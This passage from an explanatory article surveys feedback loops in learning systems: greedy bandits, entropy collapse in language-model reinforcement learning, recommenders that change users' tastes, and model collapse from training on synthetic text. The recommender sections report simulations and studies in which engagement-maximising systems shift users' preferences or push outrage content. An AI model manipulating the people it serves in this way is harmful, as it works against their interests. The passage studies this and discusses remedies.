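They also found that estimating from a limited window of recent data is a remedy that needs no deliberate experiments. Estimates from less data vary more, and so do the decisions based on them. In the policing models, however, a short memory sped up runaway loops, so whether discarding old data helps depends on what keeps the loop stuck.

*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) describes an even simpler case, in which a software agent sets prices and bids for advertising for an online retailer. If the agent bids zero, the retailer gets no advertising clicks, so the agent learns nothing more about how customers respond to adverts. A single positive bid is enough to restart data collection.

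### When greedy choice is enough

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) point out in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that experiments burden current users mostly for the benefit of later ones, and that a platform cannot force its users to try unfamiliar products. These problems add to any lost profit, so it is useful to know when a greedy learner succeeds without experimenting.

Their answer covers any problem with a finite set of options and a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is true. It depends on whether the true function has a "decoy", which is another function on the list that ranks an inferior option first but predicts that option's payoff correctly. In the opening example, the safe option pays 0.5 and the risky one pays 0.6. A function that predicts 0.5 and 0.4 instead is a decoy. A learner that believes it chooses the safe option, receives 0.5 as predicted, and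 has no reason to revise the belief.

If no decoy exists, the greedy learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. If a decoy exists and the learner starts with one sample of each option, it has some chance of choosing the decoy's option forever, so its expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Extra knowledge can remove the decoy. For example, if the learner knew that the two payoffs added up to 1.1, it could infer from a payoff of 0.5 on the safe option that the risky one pays 0.6.

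Most kinds of structure do not help this much. Suppose a shop knows that a picture and a long description each move an advert's sales above or below average by a fixed amount. A picture actually adds 0.6 and its absence subtracts 0.6, while a long description adds 0.2 and a short one subtracts 0.2. The shop believes that a picture adds 0.2, a long description subtracts 0.2 and a short one adds 0.2. It therefore uses a picture and a short description, expecting 0.4. It gets 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, as expected, although a picture with a long description would have brought 0.8.

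Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all problems with linear rewards have decoys of this kind. The same is true when rewards are polynomials, or when the learner knows only that similar options have similar payoffs. Greedy choice succeeds only on problems easy enough that any algorithm would succeed if it avoided options it had identified as inferior. Failure may still be rare, because the proof guarantees only a minimum chance of getting stuck, which can be very small.

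Natural variety in the data can make a problem easy in this sense. Suppose customers' interest in a product depends on its price, delivery time and rating, with unknown weights. If these features vary independently for each product from day to day, the products the shop shows will differ in all three respects, whatever rule it uses to choose them. The shop can then learn the weights from its sales records without ever showing a product it expects to sell badly. Small variations are enough, though learning is slower.

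The variety has to cover every feature that matters. If the shop wrongly believes that customers dislike a new brand, and only one product comes from that brand, it may never show the product and so never correct the mistake. Variety also helps only if the shop can generalise from the products it shows to those it does not. If it knows only that similar products sell similarly to similar customers, decoys are common again.

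Variety can also come from the learner's own circumstances. *Learning to bid and bundle* cites a result by den Boer and Zwart about shops that sell a limited stock over repeated seasons. The best price changes as the stock runs down, so a nearly greedy seller charges many different prices and learns from them. Greedy choice can also do well when there are very many options and many of them are nearly the best, because the learner can abandon some good options by mistake and still have others left.

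### Entropy collapse in language models

Reinforcement learning can cause a similar collapse in language models. In a common method, the model writes several answers to a maths or programming problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to correct answers. The updated model then answers the next problems. Because the model learns only from its own attempts, it cannot learn a method it never tries.

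Researchers use entropy to measure how varied the attempts are. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability p. The entropy H is the sum of −p·log p over these tokens, averaged over the text. It is zero if the model always writes the same thing. If the model chooses evenly among k tokens, H is log k, so exp(H) can be read as the effective number of choices at each step.

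In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy fell sharply at the start and then approached zero. The first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73 per cent of the fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in performance. The first 800 steps accounted for 94 and 93 per cent, so the last two thirds of the training produced only 7 per cent of the gain.

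Accuracy on test problems, R, closely followed the curve

R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b depend on the model and its training data. Accuracy therefore rises in a straight line as the effective number of choices falls towards 1, and it reaches its ceiling of b − a when the model has no choices left. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of training predicted accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve. Cui and colleagues note that studies with other models, or with training data from outside the model, have found different patterns.

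Their explanation is that training mostly reinforces what the model already does. Training raises the probability of tokens that lead to success, which lowers entropy if the token was already likely and raises it if the token was unlikely. For example, a model that uses method A for 90 per cent of its attempts and method B for the rest has an entropy of 0.33. Entropy falls to 0.20 if training moves A to 95 per cent, and rises to 0.42 if it moves B to 15 per cent. In the experiments, the likely tokens were on average also the successful ones throughout training.

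Unlike the greedy learner, a language model doesn't abandon an option completely, but a method that has become rare recovers slowly. Under the simplest training rule, a better method gains on a worse one at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that use the better method. A method used once in 1,000 attempts therefore catches up about 90 times more slowly than one used once in ten. Cui and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, and fewer than one set of eight in a hundred would contain a method used once in 1,000 attempts.

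The model learns little from problems it nearly always fails, for the same reason. Training compares each answer with the average of its group, so a group in which every answer is wrong gives no signal. If the model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, 92 per cent of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct one.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with deeper entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matches their accuracy less closely. Entropy also falls faster on problems like those in training than on other kinds.

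### Keeping the model's options open

The traditional remedy in reinforcement learning is to reward entropy directly. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, a small reward had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. An intermediate value kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy steady but made accuracy worse.

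Targeting a few tokens worked better. A token contributes more to the fall in entropy the further its probability and its success both exceed the average. The top 0.02 per cent of tokens had an average contribution of 5.7, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. One method ignores a random selection of these high-contribution tokens during training, and the other penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens that contribute most. The baseline for both was an existing technique that relaxes the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. The usual limit is a rise of about 20 per cent, which hardly restricts a token that already has a probability of 0.9 but holds one at 0.01 to about 0.012.

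The table gives the average score, in per cent, on seven sets of maths problems.

| Training method | Model with 7 billion parameters | Model with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Higher limit on rises | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Ignore some extreme tokens | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| Penalise changes to the most extreme tokens | 40.6 | 52.2 |

The larger model gained more, especially on hard competition problems, where its score on one set rose from 22 to 37 per cent. But Cui and colleagues found no relation between entropy and accuracy among these treated models. The fitted curve therefore describes training without intervention, and does not imply that more entropy always raises the highest accuracy a model can reach. A model can keep its entropy high by varying its wording without trying a new method.

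Other work suggests that variety matters mainly at certain points in an answer. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and in passages where the model checks or corrects itself. Its remedy is to add a capped entropy bonus to each token's reward signal. *PEAR* (2025), in a review of earlier work, reports that most of the benefit of this kind of training comes from a minority of high-entropy tokens.

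### Does training narrow or widen what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. The paper tests this by giving each model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models solved more when both had many attempts.

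Suppose a model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and another in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate with a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

The paper also found that the trained models' reasoning stayed within the range of what the original models would write, and that six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation did add new ways of reasoning. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger model's answers, which serve as anchor data.

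Others have reached the opposite conclusion. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer, on a wide range of tasks, and took measures to keep its entropy up. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems follow a curriculum. The order of problems could matter because a problem that the model never solves gives no signal, but practice on easier ones may raise its success rate on the harder problem enough for learning to begin.

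Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so the original model may be able to produce a solution, but too rarely for anyone to ever see it. If training raises the solution's frequency from one in a billion to one in two, the model has in practice gained an ability. Comparing the models over many attempts is more informative, but the result depends on how many attempts the researchers allow.

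The narrowing seems to result from how people train these models, and there is little reason to think it inevitable. Cui and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that there is a ceiling when entropy runs out, but attribute it to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself. The experiments that found narrowing used open models and training methods from early 2025, so they do not establish a limit for later systems.

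### Loss of plasticity

In all these cases the learner lacks the data it needs. Neural networks can also lose plasticity, meaning that long training leaves them less able to learn even from good data. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two new kinds of image. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder, and the network received fresh, correctly labelled images for each one.

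*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning because the world changes. It classifies loss of plasticity as a separate problem, a weakness of neural networks themselves. An engineer can test for it by training a new network on the same recent data. If the new network does well where the old one fails, the old one has lost plasticity. If both fail, the problem may be in the data.

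Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline by continually resetting a small number of the network's least useful units. Starting again with a new network also works. Neither method would help the learner that stopped choosing the risky option, because its data would still contain only the few trials it made before it stopped.

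## Recommenders that change what people want

The risky option in the bandit example gave a reward 60 per cent of the time, however often the learner chose it. But hearing a song or watching a video can change how much a person wants another like it. A recommender is therefore part of two loops. It learns from a listener's clicks which songs to offer next, and those songs can change the taste behind the next clicks. If someone clicks on more and more jazz, the service may have discovered a taste for jazz or created one, and the click record looks the same in both cases.

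### Interest that runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse the two loops separately. They use "echo chamber" for the effect of repeated exposure on a person's interest, and "filter bubble" for the system's narrow choice of what to show. To isolate the echo chamber, they suppose that a system shows one item over and over. The person's interest in it is a number μ, positive for liking and negative for dislike, and each showing can change it. In the simplest version,

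μ(next) = (1 + k)μ + b

This is the linear rule again, with a loop gain of 1 + k, so interest normally runs away if k is positive.

In the main theorems, each change in interest can be partly random. Interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to pass any given limit at some point, even if it later comes back. It is strongly degenerate if, for any given limit, it eventually passes that limit and stays beyond it.

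Weak degeneracy requires only that the probabilities vary continuously and that there is some level of interest at or above which a further rise is always possible, and at or below which a further fall is always possible. A long enough run of rises or falls will then take interest out of any fixed range. Such a run always has at least some minimum probability, so it is certain to happen if the system shows the item forever.

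These conditions also cover loops that most people would call stable. Suppose the gain is 0.5 and each round adds normally distributed noise. Interest keeps returning towards its resting point, but it eventually passes every level because the noise has no upper limit. But in a million rounds, it would typically move no further than about five standard deviations from that point.

Strong degeneracy also requires that no single showing changes interest by more than a fixed amount, and that interest on average rises when it is already very high and falls when it is already very low. Interest then goes to plus or minus infinity. The theorem describes a runaway loop, but it assumes that strong interest reinforces itself, which would itself need to be tested in real users.

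### Five recommenders and one simulated user

Jiang and colleagues simulated a single user and 100 items. At each step the system showed five items, and the user clicked on each with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ was the user's interest in that item. A click added δ to μ, and a pass subtracted δ. Each item had its own δ, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and initial interests ranged from −1 to 1.

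The average change per showing is δ(2p − 1). If δ is positive, interest above zero tends to rise and interest below zero tends to fall. The loop gain near zero is 1 + δ/2, which is at most 1.005, but the effect builds up over many rounds. With δ = 0.01, after about 600 showings on the average path, an item that starts with a 62 per cent chance of a click reaches 99 per cent, and one that starts at 38 per cent falls to 1 per cent.

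If δ is negative, clicks lower interest, as when a joke wears thin, and passes raise it, so interest drifts back towards even odds of a click. Jiang and colleagues state that interest diverges for every item in their simulation, but the theorem they cite applies only to items with positive δ, about half of the total.

The table lists the five recommenders they compared, starting with the one that moved the user's interests fastest.

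| Recommender | Which five items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Those with the largest δ |
| Oracle | Those the user currently likes most, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | Those with the highest click rates in a random draw from its current beliefs |
| Upper confidence bounds | Any it has never shown, then those with the highest estimate plus margin |
| Random | Any five |

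The Oracle predicts every click probability perfectly, so it keeps showing items the user already likes. The user clicks on them, and interest in them rises further. A less accurate system spreads its recommendations over more items, so no single interest moves as far. Random recommendation also moves interests, but it shows each item only a twentieth as often as the Oracle shows its top items.

The Oracle is still slower than the Optimal Oracle, because the items a user likes most at the start are not always those whose appeal grows fastest. The two would behave identically if the fastest-growing items had also become the best liked, which Jiang and colleagues call the surfacing assumption. Adding a little noise to the Oracle's rankings made interests run away faster, because chance showings let items with a larger δ catch on. Larger amounts of noise slowed the process down again. Exploration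 helps a greedy learner find the best of several fixed options, but here it can also find the items whose appeal to the user will grow fastest.

### A growing pool of items

Exposure cannot change interest in an item without limit if the system eventually stops showing it. If no item may appear more than 100 times, a system that shows five items per step needs a new item every 20 steps, so its pool must grow at least in proportion to time. If the pool grows more slowly, some items will eventually exceed any fixed cap on showings.

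Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps with a fixed pool of items, a pool that grew with the square root of time, and one that grew linearly. Both Oracles drove interests to extremes in all three cases, because new items make no difference if the system keeps choosing old ones. Thompson sampling stopped doing so only when the pool grew linearly. Random recommendation and upper confidence bounds seemed to stop even with square-root growth, but the run may have been too short to tell, since random recommendation would have shown each original item only about 130 times at that growth rate.

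An "item" in this model can be a single video or a whole category. Linear growth is harder to achieve with categories, because a video site receives new videos constantly but new categories much more rarely. A site that shows a different conspiracy video every day is still showing the same category.

### More alike without new tastes

Feedback can narrow people's behaviour even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. Algorithmic confounding occurs when training data mix what people like with what an earlier recommender showed them.

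In each round the platform added ten new items, and each user chose one item according to its value and its place in the list. A user would pick the tenth item over the first only if it seemed more than six times as valuable. In one version, the system trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for 50 more. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained on all past data in each of the next 90.

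The researchers measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two users who had each chosen 50 items, 25 of them the same, would score one third. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same items, so the researchers compared these scores with those under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true preferences.

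After a single training, similar users briefly became slightly more alike than they would have been with the ideal recommender. With repeated training, every system except the random one made them more alike than the ideal one did, and the gap grew with each cycle without a matching gain in value to users. Recommending popular items increased similarity the most across the whole population. The users who did worst relative to the ideal were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

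The simulated users already knew, on average, 98 per cent of what an item was worth to them. They therefore had little to learn from recommendations, and the model may understate how much recommendations benefit people who don't know what is available.

Confounded data also affect testing, because a new recommender that resembles the old one will look better on old clicks than one that would have shown users something different. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could raise the value to users and reduce the excess similarity. The weighting is similar to the correction for police patrol data.

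Jiang and colleagues assume that tastes change, while Chaney and colleagues hold them fixed, so their results do not conflict. Jiang and colleagues cite the film site MovieLens, where the films that were recommended and the films that people watched became less diverse over time. Either mechanism could explain this. To tell them apart, researchers need evidence about people's tastes or opinions as well as their clicks.

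### Twenty-three minutes of recommended videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, measured opinions directly. They built a site that looked like YouTube, put real videos about gun control or the minimum wage on it, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. The slanted version offered three videos on the same side as the last one and one on the opposing side, while the balanced version offered two of each. An average session lasted 23 minutes.

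The slant changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Compared with the balanced version, the slanted version raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points for conservatives. The experiments could reliably detect opinion effects of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), yet nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where opinions shifted by 0.03 among conservatives and by 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

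The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", a sequence of increasingly extreme videos. Participants watched a fixed series on the minimum wage that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and the difference had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates did respond modestly to whether the series was liberal or conservative. The researchers found that on YouTube, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

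This is good evidence against large, immediate effects. It is weaker evidence about a feedback loop, because the recommendations depended on the last video, not on the participant's viewing history, and nobody returned for a second session. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, showing an item five times would change its click probability by little more than one percentage point, even though interest eventually becomes extreme. The simulation's steps don't correspond to real time, so it does not predict how long an experiment would need to last.

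Andrew Guess, one of the researchers on the YouTube experiments, says in Pavlak (2025), *Research Record*, that extending the results to longer periods might require assumptions about how quickly persuasion wears off. The long-term effect depends heavily on that rate. Suppose each session moves opinion by 0.02, about the smallest effect the experiments could detect. The total shift levels off at 0.04 if half of any shift remains by the next session, but at 0.20, a fifth of the whole scale, if 90 per cent remains.

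The strength of the loop also depends on how long the recommender keeps using old viewing history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used automated accounts to separate the algorithm's influence from users' preferences. According to Liu and colleagues, accounts that began with a real user's extreme viewing history and then switched to moderate videos soon stopped receiving recommendations that reflected the old history. That would weaken the loop for people who make the same switch, but not for those who keep watching extreme videos.

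Bots cannot show how people respond. In Tech Policy Press' *New Study Suggests Rightwing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm*, the researcher Ribeiro makes this objection to another bot study. That study's accounts did not use real viewing histories and followed recommendations blindly.

### Seven weeks on X

A longer experiment did find a change in opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The trial ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it.

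Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no significant effect on these views.

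The accounts people follow may explain the difference. About 12 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch. After adjusting for how heavily people had used X, Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the new follows raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points. Switching the algorithm off does not undo the follows, so its earlier effects persist, as they do in the stateful models.

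This would also help to explain an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which switched the algorithm off and found no effect on political attitudes. Switching the algorithm off tests whether its effects can be reversed, so the algorithm may already have changed attitudes that did not change back. Another possible explanation is that the 24 per cent of participants who had used the chronological feed before the trial differed from the rest in how readily they changed their minds. The results held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but the researchers could not rule out unrecorded differences.

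The shift also does not have to come from self-reinforcing interests. The algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats (from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent) as well as for Republicans and independents (from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent). In the linear rule, the constant a includes any push in the same direction for everyone, while the loop gain b includes the new follows and what they add to later feeds. The experiment measured the combined effect of a and b after seven weeks.

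### What counts as a bubble

Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people to X's algorithm changed their policy views, but found no change in party loyalty or in affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a browser extension that reordered the political posts in people's real X feeds. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down did change affective polarization. The two results are compatible because the second experiment targeted hostile posts directly, while switching to X's algorithm changed many things at once.

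Liu and colleagues use "filter bubble", another ambiguous term, for recommendations that resemble what a person has already watched, which in politics usually means content they agree with. An August 2026 study of 715 American X users found the opposite. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容*, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere collected the users' feeds, surveyed their values, and found that the algorithm tended to show them posts that conflicted with those values. People reply to such posts when they are angry, and the researchers think the algorithm learns from these rare but intense reactions. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the effect fell disproportionately on Democrats. X's former head of product said the platform had since cut such recommendations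 by an order of magnitude.

A feed full of infuriating posts is a filter bubble in the sense that Jiang and colleagues use, because the selection is narrow, even though the content is not agreeable. In their model, an angry reply would count as a sign of interest. The finding concerns what the feed contains and does not by itself show that anyone's values changed.

Experiments on individual users can also miss changes that affect everyone. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what will spread, which gradually changes what is available to all users. A trial that compares two feeds on the same platform cannot detect this, because both groups read posts from writers who have already adapted to the algorithm.

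### Penalising changes in preference

Before deploying a recommender, a company could try to predict how it will change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using records of what earlier recommenders showed and what people chose.

The researchers represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and an item's features as another list, x. The user's engagement with the item is the dot product u·x, which is high when the two match. A neural network estimates the current u from the user's history. Nobody can observe u, so they assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the network until its estimates predict the choices people made.

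To test a new recommender, researchers let it pick items for a simulated user, draw the user's choice from the network's prediction, add it to the history, and repeat. This forecasts how preferences would change under a system that no real user has encountered.

The forecast does not say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining good preferences and instead choose a baseline they consider reasonably safe. They then ask how much the user would have valued the same items under the baseline preferences. The distance from the baseline is

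the sum, over all steps, of the average of (u·x − u_safe·x)

They use two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call natural preference shifts, is the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. The recommender then trains to maximise

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

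where ν₁ and ν₂ set the weight of each baseline. Suppose both weights are 1, and a recommender can keep a user interested in cooking or hook them on outrage. Outrage clips score 2 under the preferences they create, 0 under the initial ones and 0.5 under the natural ones, for a total of 2.5. Cooking videos score 1, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 2.8. The recommender now does better with cooking, although it produces half as much engagement.

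Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy with the items they expect to see. They compared short-sighted recommenders, which maximise immediate engagement, with recommenders trained for long-run engagement, which benefit from making users easier to satisfy. The table gives average total scores when training and evaluation used the simulated users' true behaviour.

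| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, long-run training produced the most engagement by shifting users' preferences so that they liked things they would originally have slightly disliked. The penalty prevented most of this shift but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but it would probably be significant to a company that earns its money from engagement.

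A real company would have to rely on the learned model, which overestimated the sums for the unpenalised recommenders. It estimated 8.91 for the one in the table, when the true sum was 6.33. For another, trained entirely inside the learned model, it estimated 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. It still ranked the penalised recommenders well above the unpenalised ones. However, because the researchers set up the simulation so that long-run training would manipulate users, the results do not show how often this happens in practice.

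Choosing the baseline is the hardest part. If the baseline is users' initial preferences, the method penalises a recommender for helping someone discover opera. Also, an earlier recommender helped form the preferences of anyone who has used the service before. Using the preferences people would develop under random recommendations instead allows tastes to change, but this baseline depends on the catalogue. If four fifths of a site's videos are outrage clips, a random recommender will show mostly outrage, and the method will treat the resulting taste for outrage as natural.

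## Generative models trained on earlier models' output

A recommender learns from people's clicks, even if it has influenced those people. A language model trained on web text also learns from text that earlier models wrote, so part of its loop may have no people in it. If a company trained each model only on samples from the previous one, D(θ) would be the model's own distribution. With unlimited samples and an exact fit, each new model would copy the previous one exactly, so every model would be a stable point and the loop gain would be exactly 1. Real training makes errors, and nothing in this loop would correct them, so they would build up over generations.

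### A normal distribution that copies itself

Suppose the real data follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The first model fits a normal distribution to 100 real samples by maximum likelihood. Its mean is the sample average, and its variance is the average squared distance of the samples from that mean. The second model does the same with 100 samples from the first, and so on. The samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so each fitted variance is on average 1 per cent too small:

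expected variance after t generations = (1 − 1/100)^t

About 37 per cent of the variance remains after 100 generations, and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Most runs end with less variance than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. The median after 100 generations is about 13 per cent of the original variance. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation, but the median still falls to about 36 per cent. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that even with this correction the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

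The mean also drifts, because each batch of samples is slightly off-centre and the next model is fitted to that batch. With maximum likelihood, the expected squared distance of the mean from its true value is 0.63 after 100 generations, exactly equal to the expected loss in variance. Each run narrows towards a spike, but in a different place. Pólya's urn behaves similarly, in that the share of each colour converges to a random value that differs between runs.

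### Why rare cases vanish first

If a word or a fact is missing from one generation's data, a model that only copies frequencies can never produce it again. Rare items can go missing by chance in a single round, but common ones are very unlikely to. The table applies when each model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly and every dataset is the same large size.

| Times the item appears in the real data | Chance it is gone after one generation | Chance it is gone after ten |
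|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | practically none | practically none |

These chances depend on how many times an item appears, not on the size of the dataset. A larger dataset protects items that were rare in a smaller one, but it also contains new items that appear only once.

Losing everything except one item takes far longer. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate that the expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. This estimate is too high when there are many possible items, because the expected number of generations cannot exceed about twice the number of samples. Their conclusion still holds, because with around a quadrillion tokens of text in existence, total collapse by this route would take more generations than anyone will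 ever train. The calculation does not rule out losing rare items much sooner.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with a paper published in *Nature* in July 2024. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Besides sampling error, they say collapse can occur because a model is unable to represent the data or because training fails to find the best fit. These errors need not average out over generations.

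Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned the model on the articles, cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on this artificial text, which was as large a dataset as the original. They measured performance by perplexity on real articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Fine-tuning on real text had lowered it from 115 to 34. When later generations saw no real text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

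The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and perplexity doubled.

Beam search probably contributed to the degradation, along with sampling error. The models used it to generate text, and it looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. It therefore favours common phrasing in every generation, even with unlimited data. The experiment shows that a small model degrades when it trains repeatedly on its predecessor's most likely text, but it does not separate the effect of beam search from the effect of finite samples.

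### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the experiment without real text, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new text on the web is added to the old text rather than replacing it. They compare the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts y from d features.

The first model fits T real cases, whose outcomes contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected squared error, measured as the excess over that unavoidable noise, is

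c = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Each later generation keeps the same T sets of features but draws new outcomes from the latest model, with fresh noise. Let wₙ be the coefficients of the nth model, and let uₙ be the error that the noise in batch n would cause if a model were fitted to that batch alone. Under replacement, the new model fits only the latest batch:

wₙ = wₙ₋₁ + uₙ

The errors are independent and each has an expected squared size of c, so the total after n generations is cn.

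Under accumulation, the model fits all n batches together. The features are the same in each batch, so the joint fit is the average of the n separate fits. The first n − 1 average to wₙ₋₁, and the newest one is wₙ₋₁ + uₙ. Hence

wₙ = [(n − 1)wₙ₋₁ + wₙ₋₁ + uₙ]/n = wₙ₋₁ + uₙ/n

The nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its error counts for 1/n, and squaring turns this into 1/n². The expected squared error is therefore

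c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. The table gives the error in units of c. In the third row, each model trains on as much data as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model.

| Training data | 1st model | 10th model | 100th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest batch only | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| All batches, real and synthetic | 1 | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Larger and larger synthetic batches | 1 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
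| A new real batch each time, keeping the old ones | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Accumulation limits the damage but does not repair it. The error u₁ from the original sample carries over in full to every later model, because the loop gain is still 1. The last row shows how much a developer loses by adding synthetic data instead of real data, since synthetic batches contain no new information about the true coefficients. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise points out that a model trained on accumulated data is worse than one trained purely on real data.

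The same sum appears when the model is a normal distribution. If each generation adds 100 samples to the pool and the next model is fitted to the whole pool, generation i reduces the expected variance by 1/i² per cent. The total loss stays below 2 per cent, however many generations there are.

### Small language models and systematic errors

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. The table shows the loss on held-out stories, where lower is better. At temperature 1 the model samples words from its own probabilities, and at lower temperatures it picks likely words more often.

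| Model | Temperature | 1st generation | 4th, accumulated | 4th, replaced | 10th, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not tested |

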